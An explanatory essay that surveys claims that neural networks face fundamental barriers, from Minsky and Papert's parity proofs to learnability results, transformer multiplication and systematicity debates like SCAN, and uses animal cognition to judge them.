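# Claims that neural networks face fundamental barriers, and what animal cognition shows about them

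## What it means to say neural networks face a barrier

A neural network is a computer program made of many small calculating units that loosely imitate the nerve cells of a brain. It learns from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. Neural networks run today's chatbots, recognise faces and write software. Since the 1960s, researchers have repeatedly argued that such networks cannot do certain things even in principle, such as compute a particular logical function, learn grammar, reason about causes, or apply a procedure to cases unlike the ones they were trained on. Each of these is a barrier claim, meaning a claim that a specified class of neural networks cannot acquire a specified ability, however much anyone scales up the networks within that class.

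Whether such claims are true matters for AI safety. *General Reasoning in LLMs* argues that if language models lack some kind of reasoning, and neither greater size nor extra software supplies it, then dangerous general AI is at least one breakthrough away. Animals are relevant because whatever thinking bees, squirrels and cats do, they also do with networks of neurons.

### Networks, training and generalisation

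A unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results and another adjustable number b, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ. Its output is φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). For example, if φ gives 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise, a unit with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and 1, and b = −1.5 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, each later layer works on the outputs of the one before, and the last gives the answer. What the network has learned is stored in the weights.

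Training begins with random weights. The program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. This method, called gradient descent, works very well when repeated over millions of examples, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best weights. It can settle in a local minimum, where every small step raises the loss even though a different set of weights would give a much lower one.

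Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, self-attention lets the calculation for one token use information from the others. The transformer then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation it can do before producing a token. Chain of thought loosens that limit by having the model write intermediate text before its answer and read that text back as input. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces the technique to 2022, when people found that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have trained "reasoning models" to write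 such text unprompted. The text need not be a record of how the model got its answer. In a New York University experiment that Quanta describes, meaningless strings of dots could substitute for readable steps.

A network generalises when it succeeds on examples it did not train on. A network trained to multiply six-digit numbers generalises in distribution if it can multiply new six-digit numbers, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Sixty-digit numbers would test out-of-distribution generalisation, which is success on inputs that differ systematically from the training examples. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats a held-out test set as the gold standard for measuring generalisation. But a test set drawn from the same source as the training data measures only in-distribution generalisation,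 and most barrier claims concern out-of-distribution generalisation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus claims that networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it, and in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* he traces this claim back to a 1998 paper.

### No weights, or no way to find them

Some claims are of a representation barrier, meaning that no setting of the network's weights computes the task. A famous early example is Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's proof about single-layer networks. Most such claims fail unless they limit the network's size or shape. The universal approximation theorem, as Tang (2026) states it in the lecture slides *Machine Learning*, covers any function f that takes d inputs between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than some fixed rate. For every tolerance ε > 0, there is a network g with |g(x)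 − f(x)| ≤ ε at every x. But the number of units in g can grow as 2ᵈ, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred inputs, far more than anyone could build.

The theorem also does not provide a method for finding the weights. A network faces a learnability barrier when suitable weights exist but training cannot find them with feasible data and computation. *Mind The Gap* (2025) calls the difference between what a network can represent and what it can learn through training an expressivity-trainability gap. Researchers can prove that good weights exist by translating a program directly into weights, a technique called neural compilation, but ordinary training fails to find them even on fairly simple problems. Training also finds shallow, parallel algorithms more easily than deep, sequential ones.

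Learnability barriers can also be proved. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) proves one for a function that outputs, roughly, whether most of a set of bits are 1. A transformer with well-chosen weights can compute this function, but gradient descent leaves a large error if the number of gradient calculations grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, even with exponentially many training examples.

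Only a different network can overcome a representation barrier, while better data or a different training signal may overcome a learnability barrier without changing the network. Both differ from a present failure, which means only that some existing model gets the answers wrong. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) start from present failures on easy deductive problems, where the best systems of the time regularly made mistakes. They infer that training for good performance on average cannot yield sound deduction, which needs "exact learning", or correctness on every input. That conclusion may be right, but it is much stronger than the evidence of present failures and needs a separate argument.

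### How much depends on the class of networks

Multiplication shows how much the truth of a barrier claim depends on its scope. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the product directly. With standard training, the transformers had under 1% accuracy, and a twelve-layer version did no better. The network soon learned the digits at both ends of the product but never learned the four in the middle, which are harder because each depends on many pairs of digits at once. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, then digit k of the product depends on every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j ≤ k.

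The team then trained a two-layer transformer differently. They included the written-out working in the training examples at first and gradually removed it until only the question and answer remained. This model reached 100% accuracy, so weights that solve the task exist even in a very small network, and the problem was the training. A second result supports this interpretation, because the network also learned the task without seeing any working when it was trained to predict the running sum behind each digit. The finding that scale does not help also needs qualifying, since Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with two billion weights that reached 95% through ordinary fine-tuning.

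The smallest design in which the gradual method worked had two layers with four attention heads, so a claim about one-layer transformers could still be true, though these experiments don't prove it. For numbers of unlimited length, the claim about transformers becomes a mathematical one about what a fixed number of layers can compute.

The claim is false if it covers all networks that learn by gradient descent. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, used a neural cellular automaton, a network that repeatedly applies one small rule to every cell of a grid. It has 321 adjustable weights and trained on binary numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits. Transformers given the same grid and training learned the single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to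 repeat it on numbers longer than those in training. Wei concludes that the difficulty comes from pairing the task with a certain layout and architecture, not from multiplication itself. That seems fair within limits, but Wei gave the network a lot of help. The grid already contains the product of every pair of bits, which is the first stage of long multiplication, and the correct algorithm provided the training target at each step, so the network did not discover multiplication from questions and answers alone.

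A language model that can use a code interpreter can multiply numbers of almost any length. The broadest claim, that no network of neurons can multiply, is false because schoolchildren can do it.

Public argument easily shifts between these scopes. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* reports on a review from February 2026. Peiyang Song, a co-author of the review, says that scaling alone is unlikely to fix all the reasoning failures of language models, and that neural networks are clearly part of the way to general AI. The headline comes from Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, who did not co-author the review and who says later in the article that we have basically found the limits of transformers.

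### Chan's list and his three requirements

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan listed barrier claims going back sixty years. He was responding to a much-publicised Apple paper on reasoning models, and had re-run some of its puzzles himself. The list starts with Minsky and Papert; the standard reply to them is that modern networks have many layers. Next is Marcus, who argued in the 1990s and 2000s that fully connected networks without internal structure could not learn important aspects of language. The field has since moved to more structured designs, such as the transformer. Chan then lists the "stochastic parrots" critique, which holds that language models string words together without regard to meaning, and a related argument that transformers cannot learn causation from statistics. In response to both, he cites work in which models give consistent causal answers that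 memorised text would not explain. The list ends with puzzles that people find easy and models fail, such as the ARC-AGI tests.

Chan's list also includes a claim from statistical learning theory. A quantity called VC dimension measures how many different patterns a class of models could fit, and according to the claim, a class that can fit almost anything will memorise its training data and learn nothing general. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, this reasoning implied that a network with even 100,000 weights should have been useless on new data. Yet by the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of weights were beating every other method at recognising images. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels. One network learned 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, yet networks of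 that kind generalise well when the labels are true. The capacity of the class therefore cannot by itself determine whether a network will generalise. The mathematics of VC dimension was sound, but it described the worst case, and people had read it as a forecast of what would happen in practice.

Chan finds a common pattern in these arguments. The critic grants that networks do impressive things, shows that they fail in a theoretical setting or on a toy problem, and concludes that the impressive things are an illusion produced by memorised examples and shallow rules of thumb. Chan objects that this conclusion treats reasoning as all-or-nothing. People also rely on rules of thumb, and he cares more about how broadly a given rule applies.

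Chan asks three things of anyone who claims that neural networks face a barrier. They should base the claim on strong empirical trends or on theory that actually applies, not on a few toy examples. They should explain why the limitation doesn't show in the abilities that lead people to expect much of language models, such as fluency and writing code, and why it will matter later. And they should explain why the limitation will persist despite researchers' efforts to remove it. On this last point, Chan notes that GPT-3 could barely do two-digit arithmetic in 2020, while the models of 2025 could often finish software tasks that take a person an hour.

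These demands are sensible, though the first and third are in tension. A theorem about a fixed kind of network is the best evidence available and will always hold, but researchers get past it by building a different kind or by letting the same kind write out its intermediate steps. The second demand is too strict for modest claims, because Bai and colleagues could be right about four-digit multiplication without explaining away the fluent English that networks produce. All three seem reasonable for claims about intelligence in general, which are the claims Chan has in mind.

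### A broad claim from 2024

Sublime (2024) makes a claim of that general sort in *The AI Race*, an article in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. Sublime argues that deep neural networks are a poor basis for artificial general intelligence, and that most future systems will be too, since deep neural networks will probably dominate for decades. Sublime gives three main reasons.

The first is that a network's input and output layers are fixed, and changing them means retraining from scratch. Sublime infers that it is "absolutely impossible" for an AI to connect to systems it was not supposed to reach. The premise still largely describes language models, which take in and put out tokens. The inference fails because the text a model writes can include commands, which the software around it can execute. Chatbots now come with web access and code interpreters. Quanta Magazine reports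 that agents, which are models embedded in this kind of software, have transformed software engineering since the autumn of 2025.

Sublime's second reason is that gradient descent needs an objective with a derivative, and for many tasks nobody can write one down, especially when the best answer is unknown. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The network gives probabilities for its possible moves, the program tries some of them, and training raises the probability of those that earned a reward. Only the probabilities need a derivative, so the reward can be a simple yes or no. AlphaGo Zero, which Sublime describes at length, had learned Go this way by 2017, so the objection was out of date when it appeared. Developers have since taken the method much further with reasoning models, rewarding them for code that runs and proofs that pass verification.

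The third reason concerns how far learning extends beyond the training examples. Sublime posits a quantity that is positive when a trained system can handle more than it practised on, and assumes without proof that for a fixed design this quantity falls to zero as the number of examples grows. If so, repeated self-training must eventually stop helping. But even then, the point where improvement stops could be well above human level, as it was in Go. Limited generalization is still a real concern. AlphaStar, a program that beat professionals at the video game StarCraft II, could at first play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew, whereas a human beginner can easily cope with a new map.

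Sublime also took the narrowness of the systems of 2023, and their blunders on simple problems, as a sign that their reasoning was an illusion. This has held up poorly as a judgment of what such systems can achieve. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Whether it did so by actually reasoning is still in dispute.

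### Three arguments from animals

Animals enter the debate in three ways, which people often confuse. One is as an existence argument. An animal brain is a network of neurons, so if it can do a task, being a network of neurons is not itself a barrier to that task. A honeybee, for instance, can learn to pick whichever pattern matches the one it has just seen, so grasping "same" requires nothing beyond neurons. This argument refutes only the broadest barrier claims, because a brain differs from a transformer in its wiring and in how it learns.

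A shortfall argument concludes that current AI lacks something essential because an animal can do a task that current AI cannot. For example, someone might argue that a squirrel keeps learning where food is throughout its life, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The weak point is the claim that the missing thing is essential, since it may turn out to be a detail that the next design adds.

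A simple-mechanism argument is that an animal's clever-looking behaviour comes from a simple process, so the behaviour alone does not show reasoning. For example, a bumblebee that seems to take other bees' advice by landing on the flowers they have chosen may only have learned to associate bees with nectar.

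## Perceptrons and the parity problem

The oldest claim on Chan's list concerns the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert (1969) studied what such machines can compute in *Perceptrons*. The perceptrons they analyse work in two stages. First, each of a set of detectors, φ₁ to φₘ, takes part of a picture as input and outputs 0 or 1. Then a single unit computes a weighted sum of these outputs and outputs 1 if α₁φ₁ + … + αₘφₘ > θ, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights α and the threshold θ but doesn't change the detectors, which the builder chooses.

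If a detector could compute anything, a single one could produce the whole answer, so the voting would add nothing and the theory would be trivial. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how much of the picture each detector takes as input and asked which patterns the machine could then no longer recognise.

### Exclusive-or

In the simplest case each detector sees one input. Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A threshold unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise, so to compute exclusive-or its weights would have to satisfy four inequalities:

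- for inputs 0 and 0, where the answer is 0: b ≤ 0
- for inputs 1 and 0, where the answer is 1: w₁ + b > 0
- for inputs 0 and 1, where the answer is 1: w₂ + b > 0
- for inputs 1 and 1, where the answer is 0: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b ≤ 0, −b is at least 0. Therefore w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which contradicts the last inequality. No weights satisfy all the inequalities, so this is a representation barrier.

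The same contradiction limits much larger machines. Minsky and Papert ask whether a perceptron can tell if a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, when each detector covers only a small region. They draw a long, disconnected figure. Changing either end connects it, but changing both leaves it disconnected. No detector covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the vote add up. If each change alone raises the vote above the threshold, both together raise it further, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Minsky and Papert add that, as far as anyone then knew, animals' receptor cells also cover only small regions, so an animal must do more than simply sum their signals to perceive connectedness. They thought only the most advanced animals could do it.

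### Parity, and how a hidden layer computes it

Parity extends exclusive-or to n inputs. It equals 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. A perceptron can compute the parity of n inputs only if at least one of its detectors is connected to all n. The university lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* call this theorem the most important result in *Perceptrons*.

Minsky and Papert used a symmetry argument, but there is a shorter proof. Suppose every detector is not connected to at least one input. For each of the 2ⁿ possible input patterns, let S be the weighted vote minus the threshold. Let T be the sum of S over patterns with an odd number of 1s, minus the sum of S over the rest. Each detector's contributions to T cancel, because flipping an input it is not connected to leaves its output the same but reverses the sign. The threshold cancels too, so T is 0. But if the machine computed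 parity, S would be above 0 for every odd pattern and at most 0 for every even one, which would make T positive. So the machine cannot compute parity.

A network with one hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output, can easily compute parity. One such network has n hidden units that each receive all n inputs, and hidden unit j outputs 1 when at least j inputs are 1. (Its weights are all 1 and its b is ½ − j.) The output unit gives the hidden units weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds ½. If five inputs are 1, the first five hidden units are on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are 1, the sum is 0.

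This construction does not conflict with the theorem, since every hidden unit receives every input. Minsky and Papert used the name "Gamba perceptrons" for machines whose detectors are themselves threshold units that receive the whole picture. The theorem is also consistent with Rosenblatt's proof that his own perceptrons could represent any classification of black-and-white images, given enough detectors. *Rosenblatt's First Theorem and Frugality of Deep Learning* calls it a myth that his machines were helpless, citing this proof. The number of detectors needed can be very large, however. For one maze-tracing task, the shallow network in that paper needs roughly (n!)ᴸ units and a deep one roughly 2Ln², where n and L set the size of the maze.

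Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem for networks with several trainable layers. They offered what they called an intuitive judgement that extending perceptrons in this way would prove "sterile". This conjecture was the part of their argument that turned out to be wrong.

### Did the book end the funding?

According to a popular story, the book killed research on neural networks and brought on the first "AI winter", the decline in AI funding in the 1970s. Papert (1988) retells the story as a mock fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*. Two sister sciences, one modelled on the brain and the other on computer programs, compete for the money of "Lord DARPA", the US defence research agency, and Minsky and Papert play the huntsman sent to kill the first sister. Papert himself thinks people took the book as proof that neural networks were finished when it had shown much less, though he concedes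 that what it suggested was misleading.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that the mathematics alone did not settle the controversy. Researchers at the time read the results in different ways. The "official" reading was that Minsky and Papert had shown that the approach had to be abandoned. Olazaran attributes the success of this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules and was then becoming an established field with its own funding and authority.

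The dates also suggest that the book wasn't the only cause of the decline in neural network research. Minsky and Papert's *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) presented results of this kind two years before the book, with support from the same defence agency, then called ARPA. The funding gap also predated the book, if KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an unsigned online history, is right. It cites an official of the Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt's work, on how much more ARPA was spending on symbolic AI. The book probably sped the decline of neural network research by giving funders and students a respectable reason to look elsewhere, but it can't explain the wider decline of the 1970s, which affected symbolic AI as well.

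### Why training still fails on parity

Minsky and Papert's contemporaries had no good way to train hidden layers. Backpropagation, an efficient method of calculating the gradient through many layers, became popular in the 1980s. It did not solve this problem for parity, although it had seemed to.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to compute the parity of a secret, randomly chosen subset of d input bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d units, which was more than enough to represent any such function. But it learned less well as d grew, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

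The explanation lies in the gradient. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct answer, written as +1 or −1, and g(x) the rate at which the output changes as one weight changes. With the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the gradient for that weight, averaged over all inputs, is

E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)].

Only the second term, which measures how strongly the target h correlates with g, depends on the secret subset. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and no single g can correlate strongly with many of them. The squares of g's correlations with all 2ᵈ parity functions add up to at most E[g(x)²], so their average is at most E[g(x)²]/2ᵈ. Summing over the weights gives the paper's bound of G²/2ᵈ on the variance of the gradient across possible targets, where G² limits the average squared size of the output's own gradient. For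 30 bits, 2ᵈ is about a billion, so the gradient points in almost the same direction whichever subset is correct, and following it reveals almost nothing about the target.

Making the network deeper or wider does not solve this problem unless its gradients are exponentially larger. The network has a gradient to follow, but that gradient is almost unrelated to the parity function it is meant to learn. Local minima do not seem to cause the failure.

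Still, the difficulty comes from not knowing which subset of the bits to use, so the result does not cover every parity task. If the task is always the parity of all the bits, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, a suitable recurrent network (one that reads its input step by step and keeps a running memory) can learn it. The formal proof of failure also assumes that the learner sees gradients with a tiny error added, which hides the even smaller signal. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the proof therefore does not show that stochastic gradient descent, which uses the gradient on a few examples at a time, must fail. The right algorithm can work out the subset from gradients on individual inputs.

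The problem is easy for a method that can compare examples. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, in which the unknowns represent whether each bit belongs to the secret subset. A little over d random examples are usually enough to solve for the subset by eliminating one unknown at a time. The learnability barrier applies to learning from averaged gradients when the final answer is the only training signal.

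### Labels for the intermediate steps

The barrier disappears when the training examples include the correct result of every intermediate step. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) arranged the parity problem as a tree. The network first computes the parity of pairs of bits from the secret subset, then combines these results in pairs until it reaches the answer. They proved that a simple recurrent network trained this way learns the task in a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with d.

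The reason is the number of candidates. A secret subset of 32 bits out of 64 could be any of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets. A label for one of the first steps is the parity of two bits, and there are only 2,016 possible pairs, so the gradient carries a usable signal.

The proof assumes that the network is wide enough, that training changes only its recurrent weights, and that each step depends on only a few earlier results. During training, the network also receives the correct earlier results in place of its own, a practice called teacher forcing. At test time it uses its own results, but its chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. Wies and colleagues extend the result to every function computable in polynomial time, if the examples include enough labelled steps.

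Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved something similar for a one-layer transformer that repeatedly takes its own output as input. With teacher forcing, it learns parity in a single gradient update. Without it, early mistakes corrupt the later steps, so Kim and Suzuki added a filter that blocks those steps until the earlier ones produce informative results. The model then learns the parity of k bits in log₂ k updates, or five for k = 32.

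They also trained such models on 64-bit inputs with 100,000 examples. The model trained only on final answers stayed at chance, and extra layers did not help. A model trained on the intermediate labels, but without teacher forcing or the filter, improved on the early steps but never got the final answer right. Adding either one allowed the model to solve the problem.

Kim and Suzuki's transformer had a lot of help. They built in a function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so the model had only to learn which positions to attend to. They also fixed the tree in advance, and even the version without teacher forcing trained on the correct result of every step. Only someone who already knows the secret subset can supply those labels. For long multiplication this costs little, since any textbook gives the steps, and Bai and colleagues' transformers benefited from them in much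 the same way. For a problem that nobody has solved, there are no such labels to give. (Whether a transformer can represent parity for inputs of any length, without writing out steps, is a separate question about fixed depth.)

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

The parity barrier depends on the training method. *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) describes problems in image reconstruction on which every training method fails. A medical scanner records y = Ax + e, where x is the image, A describes the scanner and e is noise. It takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many images fit the same measurements. A standard approach picks the one that minimises a formula favouring images with few non-zero components. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen examine whether an algorithm can produce a network that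 outputs this solution.

Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, gives the theorem in full. For any whole number K of at least 3, there are classes of such problems for which accurate networks exist, and yet:

- no algorithm can produce a network accurate to K digits on every problem in the class, and a randomised one cannot do so with a probability above ½
- some algorithm reaches K − 1 digits, but any algorithm that does so may need arbitrarily many training data
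- some algorithm reaches K − 2 digits with as few training data as one likes

A small example suggests why. Suppose we want to find the numbers x₁ and x₂ that minimize |x₁| + |x₂| and satisfy a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where a₁ and a₂ are both close to 1. If a₁ is larger, the solution is x₁ = 1/a₁ and x₂ = 0. If a₂ is larger, it is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1/a₂. A computer can read any finite number of digits of a₁ and a₂, but if all the digits it reads agree, it cannot determine which solution is right, and any answer it gives will be far from at least one of them.

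The theorem describes a limit on digital computation from approximate data, and nothing in this example involves a neural network. If an ordinary program could compute the solutions, someone could copy its answers for the training samples into a network, so the theorem rules out such a program too. It therefore gives no reason to prefer some other kind of AI.

The theorem's relevance to practical training is also limited, because it concerns specially constructed classes of problems and requires accuracy on all of them. Colbrook tested the prediction with a 19-by-20 matrix and 8,000 training samples. On a class built to make three-digit accuracy impossible, two kinds of network had errors of 0.0030 and 0.0026, and more precise input data did not help. Both met the two-digit standard of 0.01. The same research provides an algorithm that builds stable and accurate networks, called FIRENETs,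 for images that are sparse in a suitable sense and measurements that satisfy a technical condition. The networks' error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, down to a floor set by the noise. Magnetic resonance imaging can typically meet these conditions.

Colbrook and colleagues present their theorem as relevant to a real problem. Trained networks are often unstable: tiny changes to the input can produce large errors, and reconstructed scans sometimes show features that are not there. The link is uncertain. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022), which proves related limits, acknowledges that they may have no connection with the instabilities of today's networks. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) is closer to everyday practice. It proves that for many simple classification problems, training a network of fixed architecture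 gives a result that is either inaccurate or unstable, although networks that are both accurate and stable exist. The proof does not cover training in which the architecture can change to suit the problem.

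## Recombining known parts: from Fodor and Pylyshyn to SCAN

When backpropagation revived research on neural networks in the 1980s, critics shifted their arguments from pictures and bits to language and thought. A child who knows what "skip" and "twice" mean can skip twice the first time anyone asks her to. This ability to handle new combinations of separately learned parts is called compositional generalisation. Researchers have argued for almost forty years about whether neural networks can do this.

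### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument against networks dates from 1988. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attack connectionism, the view that the mind works as a neural network does. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Mental abilities come in clusters like this, which makes them systematic.
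2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbol system explains it. Such a system builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule, so if it can form one, it can form the other.
4. A network does not explain it. One node may stand for the first thought and another for the second, and nothing about networks in general requires a network with one of these nodes to have the other.
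5. So the mind, described at the level of thoughts, is a symbol system and not a network.

Someone who learns a language from a phrase book can know how to say "the cat is on the mat" but not "the mat is on the cat". Native speakers never have gaps of that kind. People don't have them in reasoning either. Anyone who can infer that John left from "John and Mary left" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Sue left".

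Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the first step to animals. If animal minds were unsystematic, some animals could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but never the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit this is an empirical question but bet that such animals are rare. If they are right, whatever makes thought systematic does not depend on language.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about what a theory of the mind must explain, though people often read it as a claim that networks face a barrier. They accept that neurons may implement a symbol system, much as transistors implement a word processor, so the fact that brains are networks doesn't refute them. They also accept that someone could build networks that always have both nodes. But they argue that a theory of the mind must then describe a mechanism that ensures this, and the only one they know of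 is a symbol system. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) defend this reading in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. On their account, a network could behave perfectly systematically and still not meet the challenge, which is to explain why there are no minds that can think one thought but not a related one.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because a symbol system can have gaps too. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that this happens if the grammar includes a rule that a certain name may only come first. They reply that such a rule is an extra complication, so symbol systems are systematic "by default". Symbol systems and networks then differ in how much one has to add to get the right result. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, published in *Minds and Machines*, objects more basically that the step from systematicity to a symbol system is an invalid inference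 to the best explanation.

### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, agreed that systematicity needed explaining and tried to produce it with a special kind of network. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he proposed representing a thought by combining "fillers", such as John, with "roles", such as the one who loves.

Let the vectors (lists of numbers) J and G stand for John and the girl, and let a and p stand for the roles of lover and loved. The tensor product J⊗a is the table that results from multiplying every number in J by every number in a. The two thoughts are then

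- John loves the girl: J⊗a + G⊗p
- the girl loves John: G⊗a + J⊗p

The network can recover the parts. If a and p have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying the first table by a gives J(a·a) + G(p·a) = J, so John is the lover. The same operation binds any filler to any role, so a network that can form the first table can also form the second. Yet John's vector can be spread over many units, so no single unit has to stand for him.

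Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of such a table are not present in it the way the word "John" is present in a sentence, and so can't cause anything. That objection seems weak, because a later layer can extract J with one multiplication and act on the result.

A better objection is that networks don't have to use tensor products, so Smolensky showed how a network could be systematic but not why every mind is. Other researchers proposed different designs, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

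### Marcus on rules and infants

Marcus's 1998 claim that networks break down outside the range of their training data gave the dispute a form that experiments could test.

His main example was the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Suppose a network has one input unit and one output unit per binary digit, and trains only on even numbers, with examples such as 0010 gives 0010 and 1010 gives 1010. Asked about 1111, people answer 1111, but the network typically answers 1110.

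The gradient explains the failure. For a weight that carries input x to a unit, ∂L/∂w = δx, where δ measures how the loss changes with that unit's total input. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the gradient for every weight leading from that digit is 0, and training never changes those weights. The last output unit, meanwhile, learns to always output 0.

Weights that compute the identity function exist, so the barrier is to learning them, and it depends on how the network is laid out. If a single input unit receives the whole number as a quantity, one weight of 1 copies every number, odd or even. A network that applies the same weights to each digit also avoids the problem, because what it learns about one digit carries over to the rest.

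Marcus and three colleagues then looked for such rules in seven-month-old infants, in a study published in *Science* in 1999. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences", which followed the pattern ABA ("ga ti ga") for some infants and ABB ("ga ti ti") for others. The test sentences used only new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed beside the loudspeaker, and the researchers measured how long the infants looked at it while each sentence played. In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 infants looked longer when the pattern differed from the one they had heard. A later experiment compared AAB with ABB, to check that infants weren't only noticing a doubled syllable.

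The infants could not have relied on which syllables tend to follow which, because the test syllables were new. Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule with variables, and that standard networks could not do this. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman responded with a network that distinguished the patterns after being trained to judge whether successive syllables were the same. Marcus objected that the training signal had given the network the rule. But infants also begin the experiment with some abilities or knowledge, whether from evolution or from seven months of listening, and honeybees can learn to recognise sameness too. The experiment shows that infants generalise beyond the syllables they heard, but not that they use symbols to do so.

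### The SCAN test

By 2017 recurrent networks led the field in machine translation, which seemed to suggest that they could recombine words. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested such networks on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that the network has to translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where "opposite left" means turning left twice to face backwards.

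The team tried 180 network configurations, with five training runs each, and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

| Training commands | Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" on its own, plus all commands without it | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
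| "Jump" on its own, plus all commands without it | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" comes from the training outputs. The action LTURN also appears in the outputs for commands such as "walk left", so training includes many examples of it in longer sequences. JUMP appears only as the output for "jump". The network's internal vectors reflect this difference. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, "run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" and its nearest neighbour scored only 0.15.

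The test is arguably unfair because a learner that knows no English has little reason to treat "jump" as the same kind of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni therefore added some combined "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with eight of these commands and 88.4% with 32. So the network could generalise, but it needed many more examples than a learner with a rule for "twice" would. Oddly, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

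*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Other designs soon did better on SCAN. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent network that substantially outperformed earlier ones. Convolutional networks, which slide the same small set of weights along the input, also improved on the original results, though *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were not systematic. The low scores were therefore evidence about particular networks and training methods, which researchers had reason to change.

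### Training a network to recombine

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer but changed the training. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small learning problems to get better at learning new ones. Here each problem, or episode, used its own invented language. The transformer received example phrases with their meanings and had to produce the meaning of a new phrase. It trained on 100,000 episodes, and its weights stayed fixed during the test.

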